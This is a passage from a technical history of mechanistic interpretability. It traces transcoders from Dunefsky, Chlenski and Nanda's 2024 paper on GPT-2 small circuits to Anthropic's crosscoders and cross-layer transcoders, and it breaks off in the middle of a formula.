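# Transcoders and circuit tracing: from a 2024 academic paper to Anthropic's attribution graphs and the open circuit-tracer library

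## Features, MLP layers and circuits: the problem as it stood in early 2024

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained neural network computes from the numbers inside it, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. One of its tools is the transcoder, a second, more readable network that imitates one component of a language model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed the idea on small open models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended it at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in *Circuit Tracing*, and wrote that the core logic of their method was essentially that of the 2024 paper. Two months later, an open software library let anyone with a graphics card use a version of Anthropic's method. Since the method moved from outside researchers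 to a laboratory and back, this history raises the question of what each side added and how much of the outsiders' later work the laboratories adopted.

Besides Anthropic, four organisations recur in this report. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, where Neel Nanda has led an interpretability team. EleutherAI is a non-profit that trains and releases open models, including the Pythia family used in many early experiments. Goodfire is a start-up that builds interpretability tools. Decode Research runs Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of models. The university researchers are often doctoral students, as Jacob Dunefsky was at Yale and Philippe Chlenski at Columbia. People move between these groups. Nanda is the second author of Anthropic's 2021 paper on transformer circuits, and Hoagy Cunningham, who led an outside group's work in 2023, was among Anthropic's authors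 by May 2024.

### How a transformer computes

A transformer, the design behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, the list is 512 numbers long. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, and each block adds something to it twice:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

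Here $x_{\text{pre}}$ is the vector at one token position as it enters the block, and the sum runs over the block's attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to this one. The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one input for each of its neurons, then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. There are typically four times as many neurons as entries in the vector, so a second matrix brings the result back to the original length. After the last block, another matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

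The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so at any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have written. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated it as a communication channel, and most later work, including transcoders, depends on that view. Because each layer reads a sum, an analyst can split that sum into parts and ask how much each earlier component contributed. The 2021 paper left out MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models of at most two layers, partly because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far", and called this a major weakness.

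### Why neurons mislead, and what a feature is

The obvious way to study an MLP layer is to look at its neurons one by one and note what text makes each of them fire. Some neurons respond to one clear subject, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and neurons with one clear subject seem to be the exception in large language models.

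The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in a tiny network with two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually active, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, spread like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active,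 its neighbours look slightly active too. Rare features seldom collide, and the nonlinearity can filter out much of the noise that remains. Elhage, Hume and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

Superposition may not fully explain why single neurons respond to several features. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition and still found such neurons. They illustrate the reason with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues gave up on building models without such neurons and turned to decomposing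 ordinary models after training.

For that they used a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a wide network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce a model's activations from themselves:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ has far more entries than $x$, and training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total activity in $z$, which keeps most entries at zero on any given token. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. Its row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, the encoder vector, determines when it activates, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder vector, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In a made-up example from Dunefsky and colleagues, the word "me" in "Sally threw the ball to me" might activate one SAE feature for personal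 pronouns, another for indirect objects and a third for playing sports.

In the autumn of 2023, two groups published results with SAEs on language models within weeks of each other. One was at Anthropic, and the other had members at EleutherAI, the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Apollo Research and MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), from the second group, had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict where the feature would fire. SAE features scored higher on this test than neurons and standard statistical decompositions, though the lead shrank with depth and had almost vanished by the final layer. One of their features fires only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the score of the token "s", as expected. At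 Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues took a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of its activations, and concentrated on a run that yielded 4,096 features. There was serious doubt about whether this would work on a large commercial model until May 2024, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet.

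Despite this success, researchers had not fully settled what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues had weighed three definitions in 2022 and leaned towards a slightly circular one, in which a feature is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. In practice, researchers used the word for whatever sparse units their tool learned, hoping that each one stood for a single recognisable concept.

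### Circuits, attribution and frozen attention

A list of features shows what a model represents. To learn how it computes one representation from another, researchers look for a circuit, which is a small part of the model's computational graph that accounts for most of its behaviour on some task. In a feature circuit, the nodes are mainly features, and an edge means that one feature helps to cause another. Researchers find a circuit by giving each edge a score, called its attribution, and discarding the weak edges.

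One way to get attributions is patching: running the model on one prompt, overwriting an internal activation with its value from a different prompt, and observing how the output changes. Cunningham and colleagues did this on sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", with a second version in which Vanessa replaced Bob. To move the model's predictions a given distance towards those for the second version, they needed to overwrite fewer SAE features than principal components, which are a standard way of splitting up the same activations.

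Patching needs a separate run for each thing it tests, so researchers often use a cheaper estimate, activation times gradient. If $z$ is the activation of an earlier feature and $z'$ that of a later one, the attribution is

$$z \cdot \frac{\partial z'}{\partial z}$$

The gradient is the amount by which $z'$ changes per small unit of change in $z$. Where the connection is linear, the estimate is exact. If $z' = 3z + 2c$ and $z$ is 4, then $z$ contributes 12 to $z'$ and $2c$ contributes the rest. The gradient is 3 on every input, so it can be reused.

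The connection between two features in different layers of a transformer is not linear, because there are attention and MLP layers between them. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked around this problem for attention by dividing each head into two halves. One half, the QK circuit (for "query" and "key"), determines which positions the head attends to. It uses the vectors at two positions to compute a score for how strongly the later position should draw on the earlier one. The softmax function then turns these scores into fractions that add up to one, and the resulting table is the attention pattern.

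The OV ("output" and "value") circuit determines what the head moves once the attention pattern is given. It is a fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$, that maps the vector at the source position to what the head adds at the destination.

All of an attention head's nonlinearity is in its QK half. The analyst therefore runs the model once, records every attention pattern, and treats the patterns as constants, which makes each head a linear map. Dunefsky and colleagues adopted this practice. Anthropic did the same in 2025 and also froze the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream before each layer. With the patterns frozen, the analysis can follow information from one token to another, but it can't explain why the head attended to the source token.

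### Where sparse autoencoders stall

MLP layers offered no such convenient split. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a hypothetical analyst who has one SAE on the residual stream before an MLP layer and another on the layer's output, and wants to know what activates a particular feature in the second. She patches features in the first SAE on one prompt and finds that a feature for Polish last names matters. She cannot tell from this measurement whether a feature for English last names might activate the later feature just as well on another prompt, or whether there are prompts where the Polish feature fires and the later one stays at zero.

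Switching from patching to gradients does not help, and the algebra shows why. Write $d$ for the decoder vector of the Polish-surname feature, $e$ for the encoder vector of the later feature, and $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ for the two weight matrices of the MLP layer. As long as the later feature is active, and leaving normalisation aside, the gradient between them is

$$\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = e^{\top}\, W_{\text{out}}\; D(x)\; W_{\text{in}}\, d$$

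Everything here is a fixed weight except $D(x)$, a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of each neuron's nonlinearity at the current input. With ReLU, each slope is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and which neurons are on depends on the input. A frozen attention head also depends on the input, but only through one number per pair of positions. That number multiplies a fixed matrix, which can be studied separately. In the MLP layer, thousands of input-dependent slopes sit in the middle of the product, so they can't be factored out in the same way.

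The effect appears even in a single neuron. Let its output be $\text{ReLU}(z + c - 5)$, where $z$ is the activation of the Polish-surname feature and $c$ is the contribution from the rest of the residual stream. On a prompt with $z = 2$ and $c = 4$, the output is 1, the slope is 1, and the surname feature's attribution is $1 \times 2 = 2$. On a prompt with $z = 2$ and $c = 1$, the neuron is off and the attribution is 0, although the surname feature is just as active. The attribution of 2 on the first prompt also overstates the feature's effect, because deleting the feature would lower the output only from 1 to 0.

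Tracing individual neurons does not solve this problem, because an SAE feature is typically a dense mixture of many neurons, and a circuit that listed each one with its own threshold would be too large to read. Averaging attributions over many prompts gives a more general result, but it loses the information the analyst wanted about the particular prompt being studied.

Several people had tried to get past the obstacle. *Case Studies in Reverse-Engineering Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) describes a two-week sprint under Nanda at MATS, in which Dunefsky, Chlenski and others traced individual SAE features back through MLP layers by linearising the layers. The transcoder paper later listed that work among the attempts whose results held only for a given input. For *Finding Sparse Linear Connections Between Features in LLMs*, another post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI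 safety research), researchers placed SAEs before and after an MLP layer of Pythia-70M and trained a sparse set of connections directly between their features. They found that a large fraction of the later features behaved as if the layer computed them linearly, so these features do have a connection to earlier ones that holds across inputs. The nonlinearity matters for the remaining features, and a linear map explains little about them.

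The obstacle matters less to an analyst studying a single prompt, since a link measured on that prompt can soundly answer a question about it. Anthropic's 2025 graphs also describe one prompt at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to describe what an MLP layer does across all inputs, which they argued SAEs could not do however well they were trained. So instead of decomposing the activations on either side of the layer, they trained a sparse network, the transcoder, to stand in for the layer.

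## 2024: transcoders and where the idea came from

In the months before Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's paper, at least two groups had tried training a sparse network to stand in for an MLP layer, but neither had taken the idea far. Their paper added a way to trace circuits with such networks and the first published measurements of how well they work.

### Earlier attempts

One attempt was a side experiment in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* (2023), in which Marks and Mueller released a set of SAEs for Pythia-70M and the software used to train them. The software had an experimental option called an MLP stretcher, which learned to predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a wide, sparse hidden layer. The name reflects the idea that if features are the neurons of a sufficiently large model, one way to find them is to stretch a small layer into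 a large one. Marks and Mueller credited the suggestion to Max Li, wrote that the results "seemed decent", and dropped the idea. Dunefsky and colleagues cite this work under Li's name.

Anthropic's interpretability team got somewhat further. In a January 2024 note in *Circuits Updates*, Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah observed that a sparse network that predicts a transformer's activations at one point from those at an earlier point would approximate part of the computation between them. They had tried this in three places. One network predicted the values of an MLP layer's neurons after the nonlinearity from their values before it. Another, of the kind researchers now call a transcoder, predicted what an MLP layer would write to the residual stream from the residual stream entering the layer. They had also just begun trying this on attention layers.

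Both MLP versions gave interpretable features, though Templeton and her co-authors could not yet tell whether these were better or worse than SAE features. They thought the real benefit was for circuit analysis. Such a network's input weights read from the residual stream and its output weights write to it, so an analyst can multiply one layer's weights directly with another's. Elhage and colleagues had done this in 2021 for models without MLP layers, and the new networks would extend their analysis to models with them. The note contained no measurements, and Anthropic asked readers to treat notes like this one as remarks at a lab meeting.

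Dunefsky and colleagues wrote that transcoders had been "proposed, but not explored" in these two sources. That slightly understates the earlier work, since both groups had trained such networks and looked at the results. But neither had published a comparison with SAEs or traced a circuit. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), a follow-up by other researchers, similarly credits Li and Templeton and their colleagues with the proposal, and Dunefsky and colleagues with the first rigorous evaluation.

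### A student paper with laboratory connections

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda first published *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models* as a forum post on 30 April 2024. The paper followed in June and later appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Its title page lists Yale and Columbia as the universities of the two students, Dunefsky and Chlenski, but gives no affiliation for Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and wrote part of its *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* with his colleague Arthur Conmy.

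The paper was therefore only partly academic. The two students, Dunefsky and Chlenski, did the work in Nanda's group at the MATS mentoring programme in the winter of 2024 and during an extension afterwards. The programme's website lists both as MATS fellows. Dunefsky also had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that funds work on risks from advanced AI, among other things. He worked out the mathematics of the circuit analysis, wrote the code and ran the case studies. Chlenski trained the transcoders for GPT-2 small, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019. Nanda supervised and came up with the idea of using transcoders to reverse-engineer features.

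Anthropic influenced the paper partly through conversation. In it, Dunefsky and colleagues thank Batson, one of the four people who signed the January note, for a discussion that prompted the work. They also thank Tom Henighan, another member of the Anthropic team, in their April post. So when Anthropic built on the paper in 2025, it was returning to an idea that its own staff had sketched and shared, and that the paper had developed into a working method with evidence. The three researchers had heard the name "transcoder" around MATS and did not know who had coined it.

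### What a transcoder computes

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE. For an MLP layer with input $x$, Dunefsky and colleagues define

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and train it to minimise

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|z\|_1$$

The loss differs from the SAE's only in the first term, because a transcoder takes the MLP layer's input and is trained to predict its output. $\lambda_1$ sets how much accuracy training trades for sparsity. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. Its transcoder has over 23,000 features, of which perhaps a few dozen are active on a given token.

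This small change matters because it puts a transcoder feature's encoder vector on the input side of the MLP layer and its decoder vector on the output side, so each feature connects the two. An SAE trained on the layer's output has both vectors on the output side. An analyst who works backwards to one of its features still has no simple way to trace it through the MLP layer. In the April post, Dunefsky and colleagues compared the SAE to a debugger, which lets a programmer stop a program and read its variables. They compared the transcoder to a tool that replaces one subroutine with a version people can read.

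### Splitting an edge into two factors

The gain for circuit analysis follows from a few lines of algebra. The residual stream that a later layer reads is a sum that includes the outputs of all the earlier MLP layers. If transcoders imitate those MLP layers well, each MLP output is itself a short sum of decoder vectors weighted by activations. Let $d_i$ be the decoder vector of an earlier feature $i$ and $z_i$ its activation on the current token, and let $e'$ and $b'$ be the encoder vector and bias of a feature in a later layer. The later feature takes the dot product of $e'$ with the whole stream $x'$, and that dot product splits along with the sum:

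$$e' \cdot x' + b' \;\approx\; \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot e') \;+\; \text{terms from the token, attention and biases}$$

Feature $i$ therefore contributes

$$z_i \times (d_i \cdot e')$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product $d_i \cdot e'$ depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every prompt. If the dot product is 0.4, an earlier feature with an activation of 3.0 contributes 1.2 to the later feature. On another prompt, where the earlier feature's activation is 0.5, it contributes 0.2. Dunefsky and colleagues call the dot product input-invariant and the activation input-dependent.

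In an SAE analysis, the slopes of thousands of neurons sit between the two features, and these slopes change with the prompt. Each threshold in a transcoder belongs to a single feature, whose activation already reflects whether the input exceeded it. The later feature's threshold still matters, so a contribution can overstate the effect of deleting the earlier feature, just as an attribution through a single neuron can. The formula also covers only the direct route from one feature to the other. An effect that passes through a feature in a layer between them appears as two successive edges. The 0.4 is strictly constant only without the normalisation step before each layer, which Dunefsky and colleagues handled by treating its scale as a fixed number for the prompt.

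Transcoders can resolve the Polish surname puzzle that patching could not. In one case study, the weights showed that a layer 6 feature of GPT-2 small got its strongest connections from two layer 0 features, one that responds to endings such as "kowski" and "owicz" and another that responds to English names such as Hawkins and Robertson. An analyst can therefore tell, without running a prompt, that English surnames also increase the later feature's activation.

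Weights alone do not show which features mattered on a given prompt, because a strong connection from an inactive feature contributes nothing. Dunefsky and colleagues show a layer 6 feature for which the layer 0 features with the largest dot products differ from the ones that contributed most on a sample prompt. For two later features, they also compared the earlier features that ranked highest by weight with those that contributed most over a dataset, and judged the weights a decent guide. But two features is a very small sample, and a dot product can be large for two features that never occur in the same text.

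### Attention heads, de-embeddings and the path search

Features also influence one another across tokens, through attention heads. For this, Dunefsky and colleagues kept the attention pattern fixed, as Elhage and colleagues had. If a head gives the source token $s$ the attention score $A_{t,s}$ when it computes its output at token $t$, then that source contributes

$$A_{t,s}\;\big(W_{OV}^{\top}\, e'\big) \cdot x_s$$

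to the later feature at $t$, where $x_s$ is the residual stream at the source. The vector $W_{OV}^{\top} e'$ is the direction that, when present at the source token, the head converts into something the later feature responds to. The analyst can treat it as the encoder vector of a new, imaginary feature at the source token and repeat the earlier calculation there. For example, suppose the attention score is 0.5, a transcoder feature at the source has activation 3.0, and its decoder vector has a dot product of 0.4 with the converted direction. Its contribution through the head is then 0.5 × 3.0 × 0.4 = 0.6. The score of 0.5 is another number that depends on the prompt.

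The same algebra works at the start of the network, where the residual stream contains just the token vectors. If $W_E$ is the matrix of token vectors for the whole vocabulary, then $W_E^{\top} e$ gives the direct effect of each token on a feature with encoder vector $e$. Dunefsky and colleagues call these scores the feature's de-embedding, and they compute them from the weights alone. For one layer 0 feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature appears to respond to surnames, mainly Polish ones. De-embeddings are most informative for early features. A feature in layer 8 gets much of its input from other features and heads, and its de-embedding leaves out that input.

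To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature on one token of one prompt and work backwards:

1. Compute how much every earlier feature and attention head contributes to the starting feature.
2. Keep the $k$ largest contributions and delete the rest.
3. For each survivor, find its own largest contributors, which extends every path by a step.
4. Keep only the $k$ most important paths.
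5. Repeat until the paths reach the chosen length.
6. Merge the remaining paths into one graph, with a score on each node and edge.

The search is greedy. It discards weak branches at each step and never goes back to them, so an effect made up of many small contributions can be missing from the graph. The published code includes a case study of a feature that fires largely on the word "caught", and the study discusses a situation where the search missed part of what the model was doing.

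### How good the transcoders were

All of this depends on the transcoder being as readable as an SAE and imitating the layer closely. The April post includes a first, informal check of readability. Dunefsky and colleagues took the first 30 regularly active features of a transcoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and looked at the text that activated each one most strongly. Five features each fired on a single token, four on forms of a single verb, and 20 on more complex patterns. They found no pattern in the remaining one.

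For the paper, they ran a blind comparison of 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the input to the same layer. They chose the input so that both sets of encoder vectors would read from the same place. They shuffled the 100 features, looked at the strongest-activating examples for each, and wrote down a verdict before finding out which network the feature came from.

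| Verdict | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| of which tied to one token regardless of context | 6 | 16 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

A lead of 41 to 38 could easily be chance, and Dunefsky and colleagues claimed only that the two were about equally interpretable. The gap in single-token features is larger and, if real, would mean that more of the transcoder's readable features depend on context. But the comparison covered only one layer of one model, and the people who proposed the method also judged the features. Looking only at the strongest examples also makes any feature seem easier to interpret, because patterns are often less clear at lower activations.

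Dunefsky and colleagues also compared how transcoders and SAEs trade off sparsity against fidelity. They used L0, the average number of features active per token, for sparsity. To measure fidelity, they replaced one MLP layer with its transcoder, ran the model on 3.2 million tokens of web text, and checked how much worse it predicted the next token. They trained several transcoders and SAEs with different values of $\lambda_1$ to compare the whole trade-off. They did this for layer 8 of GPT-2 small (120 million parameters) and layer 15 of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. This time they trained the SAEs on the layer's output, as is usual.

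In all three models, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better. Dunefsky and colleagues had expected them to do worse, because a transcoder has to reproduce the layer's computation while an SAE only has to reconstruct its own input. The comparison may have favoured the transcoders, because the team lacked the computing power to tune the learning rate for both and used the value tuned on transcoders for the SAEs.

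Swapping out one layer is also a weak test. In these models, replacing an MLP layer's output with its average over the whole dataset raised the loss by only about a tenth of a nat (the unit of loss in natural logarithms) or less, so even a poor transcoder could score well. Dunefsky and colleagues suspect that dropout causes this in GPT-2 small. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which encourages backup circuits.

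In a harder test from the April post, transcoders replaced all twelve MLP layers of GPT-2 small at once, and the loss rose from 3.59 nats to 4.23. This means the model's probability for the correct next token fell, in the geometric average, to a little over half of what it had been. With the first and last MLP layers left in place, the loss was 4.06. Dunefsky and colleagues called this decent fidelity. The increase in loss still matters for circuit analysis, because a circuit that runs through many layers relies on all of their transcoders at once.

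### Working out a feature without reading the text

Good scores on these measures would not show that the circuits are useful, so Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by picking transcoder features in GPT-2 small and trying to work out what each responds to from the circuit alone. The analyst could not look at the tokens of any prompt or at connections running directly from tokens to a feature, but could look at connections between features on a prompt and at anything that came from the weights, including de-embeddings. These rules were meant to prevent confirmation bias, since it's easy to find a plausible circuit for a feature whose meaning you already know.

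Their main example is feature 355 in layer 8, which they chose because it was the 300th regularly active feature in the list. On one prompt it fired strongly at token 37. The path search showed what had contributed:

- At token 37 itself, there were two layer 0 features whose de-embeddings were mostly semicolons, and a layer 6 feature that drew mainly on those two.
- At token 36, there was a layer 0 feature for years such as 1973 and 1967.
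- At token 35, there was the layer 6 surname feature with the Polish and English connections.
- At token 31, there was a layer 0 feature for an opening parenthesis.

The combination of an opening parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon suggested an academic citation with more than one reference. A second prompt gave similar results, plus a small contribution from a feature for words such as "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". When the researchers finally looked at the text, they found that the feature under study activated most strongly on semicolons inside citations, as expected. It also activated, more weakly, on semicolons in ordinary parentheses, which the analysis had not predicted.

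A reader of the April post objected that the rules still let an analyst roughly reconstruct the end of the prompt from layer 0 features, which are close to being labels for individual tokens, and guess the rest without a circuit. The objection has some force, but the path search also picked out three earlier positions that mattered from everything before token 37, which a reconstructed prompt would not do. In the paper, Dunefsky and colleagues ran most of their case studies under stricter rules. They counted eight studies in the text, six of them restricted, but listed nine in a table, seven of them restricted.

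In another blind study, the method led to the wrong hypothesis about a feature that fires on economic statistics. Dunefsky and colleagues published this study with the others for the sake of openness.

### The greater-than circuit

The blind studies explained single features. Dunefsky and colleagues also studied a whole behaviour, one that other researchers had already analysed. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues had studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model correctly favours endings above 32. Hanna and colleagues found that MLP layer 10 plays an important part in this, and examined that layer neuron by neuron.

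Dunefsky and colleagues first ran their path search on a single prompt. It led to features in the layer 10 transcoder that received information about the start year through one attention head in layer 9. This agreed with earlier work, which is some reassurance that the search finds real structure. They then ran 100 prompts, one for each start year from 00 to 99, and ranked the layer 10 features by how much their activation varied across prompts. For the top features, they compared a de-embedding score, which measures how strongly each possible start year drives the feature, with the feature's direct effect on the output, which shows which end years it makes more likely. The leading features responded to particular ranges of start years and favoured particular ranges of end years, which is easier to follow than the behaviour of individual neurons.

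They also tested how many features the task needs by keeping only the highest-ranked ones and setting the others to zero. Most of the features near the top helped, but including the 24th made the model noticeably worse at preferring later years. The original MLP layer may contain something that works against the task and that other parts of the model outweigh, or the transcoder may have learned a feature that the layer doesn't have. The experiment can't show which, because it only switched transcoder features on and off and didn't test the original layer. Goodfire returned to the greater-than task in 2025, using the kind of graph that Anthropic had developed by then.

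### Parallel work at Fudan

In May 2024, between the forum post and the paper, Xuyang Ge and colleagues at Fudan University published *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They too replaced the MLP layers of GPT-2 small with transcoders, and they added SAEs on the outputs of the attention layers. Once the attention patterns are fixed, every connection in the resulting graph is linear, so attributions can be computed exactly.

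The two methods have different purposes. Dunefsky and colleagues start from a single feature, follow the strongest paths backwards, and focus mainly on connections that hold for all inputs. Ge and colleagues build a graph for a prompt, which can extend to the model's output, and drop unimportant nodes during the backward pass. Their SAEs also split what an attention layer writes into features, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues trace straight through each head to the source token. Ge and colleagues applied their method to three known behaviours: matching brackets, repeating a sequence from earlier in the text, and working out which of two people is the indirect object of a sentence.

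The two papers use "local" differently, which can mislead anyone who reads both. For Dunefsky and colleagues, "local" means true of one input and "global" means true of the model in general. Ge and colleagues call a circuit "local" if it explains a feature in the middle of the network, rather than running from the input to the output. Their approach is closer to the graphs Anthropic published in 2025, which also describe one prompt from the input tokens to the output. The lasting contribution of Dunefsky and colleagues was the factorisation.

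### Limits that Dunefsky and colleagues conceded

Both groups froze the attention patterns, so they did not explain the QK half of attention, which determines which tokens each head attends to. This omits the main part of the explanation for behaviours that depend mostly on that choice, such as repeating an earlier sequence.

Dunefsky and colleagues also acknowledged that a transcoder only approximates the layer it replaces. Their factorisation assumes that the two outputs are equal, and their graphs have no node for the difference, so a path can look complete even when the missing part of a layer's output was what mattered. They found the largest errors in the first and last layers. They guessed that GPT-2 small uses its layer 0 MLP to extend the token embeddings, and that the last layer does something similar for the output.

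They also did not claim to have shown that the method works in general. They had a handful of case studies, nearly all in GPT-2 small, and the largest model they trained a transcoder on had 1.4 billion parameters. They released the code and the twelve GPT-2 small transcoders so that others could try the method, and Neuronpedia soon put the layer 8 transcoder online with about 22,000 feature pages. Neuronpedia still lists the set as a release by Dunefsky and Chlenski.

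Even the input-invariant connections, the method's main advantage, are messier than the algebra suggests. Many layer 0 features have some connection to any given later feature, and a graph is small only because few of them are active on a particular prompt. Dunefsky tried to fix this by adding a training penalty that pushed a transcoder towards having only a few strong connections to the features of an SAE on the MLP layer's output. The transcoder features often came out polysemantic and the connections looked strange, so he set the idea aside.

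## October 2024 to March 2025: Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues had trained a separate transcoder for every MLP layer, an arrangement researchers now call per-layer transcoders (PLTs). If a concept matters in ten layers, ten transcoders can each learn a feature for it, and a path through the graph may have to pass through all ten before it reaches a different concept. This duplication had already appeared on a small scale in the citation case study in GPT-2 small, where three features in the circuit, spread over two layers, detected little more than a semicolon.

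One reason to expect this repetition is that, in several families of open models, the residual stream vector grows roughly exponentially in length from layer to layer, as Heimersheim and Turner had observed. Each layer rescales the vector before reading it, so old information fades unless some layer writes it again more strongly. Ameisen and colleagues saw the same growth in their research model and concluded that a transformer must keep amplifying whatever its later layers still need. With PLTs, each round of amplification can appear as a separate feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", to which the answer is "Denmark", one path through the PLT graph had seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features.

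### Crosscoders

Anthropic's remedy came out of an October 2024 research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024). The note starts from a hypothetical model in which features 1 and 2 are present at some layer, the MLP layers two and three steps later combine them into feature 3, and all three persist for one more layer. Separate SAEs on those five layers would learn 13 features, and most of the arrows between them would show only that a feature persists into the next layer. Ideally, the graph would have three features and two arrows, from features 1 and 2 to feature 3.

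A crosscoder is an SAE that reads from several layers at once and reconstructs all of them from one shared list of features:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W^{l}_{\text{enc}}\,a^{l}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{l}(x) = W^{l}_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^{l}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $a^l(x)$ is the model's activation vector at layer $l$. Each feature has a single activation per token but a different decoder vector for each layer. A crosscoder therefore treats patterns in different layers as the same feature if they occur on the same tokens, even if they point in different directions. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and found that most features peaked in one layer and faded in the layers around it, often gradually. The features' decoder directions were more stable than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even across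 layers where the feature stayed strong. A method that required a feature to keep the same direction in every layer would have split many of these features into several.

They compared this crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs, one per layer. The crosscoder had a much lower loss with the same total number of features, but it did worse with the same amount of computation, needing about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss at large budgets. It needed clearly fewer features over the whole model to reconstruct all the layers to a given accuracy, which is the measure that matters most for circuits.

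An ordinary crosscoder can't be used to trace a circuit, because its features may read from layer 12 and write to layer 3, while a transformer computes only forwards. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tried a "weakly causal" version, in which each feature reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. It used computation slightly more efficiently than the unrestricted crosscoder but needed three to four times as many features. They also mentioned preliminary experiments with cross-layer transcoders, which read the residual stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs from that layer onwards. They warned that the causal description such a tool gives "likely differs from that of the underlying model", a concern that became a separate debate in 2025 and 2026.

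A crosscoder can also span two models, which lets researchers look for differences between them. *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* describes an attempt by outside researchers to reproduce this use on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The post also reports Nanda's finding that training cross-layer crosscoders was quite sensitive to the initial length of the decoder vectors.

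### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues published the full method on 27 March 2025. A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, has a set of features for each layer of the model. The features at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$ as it enters that layer's MLP:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\big)$$

This is a transcoder's encoder with a different nonlinearity. The larger change is in the output. Each feature has one decoder vector for its own layer and another for every later layer, so the features at layer $\ell$ and at all earlier layers jointly reconstruct the output $y^\ell$ of that layer's MLP:

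$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

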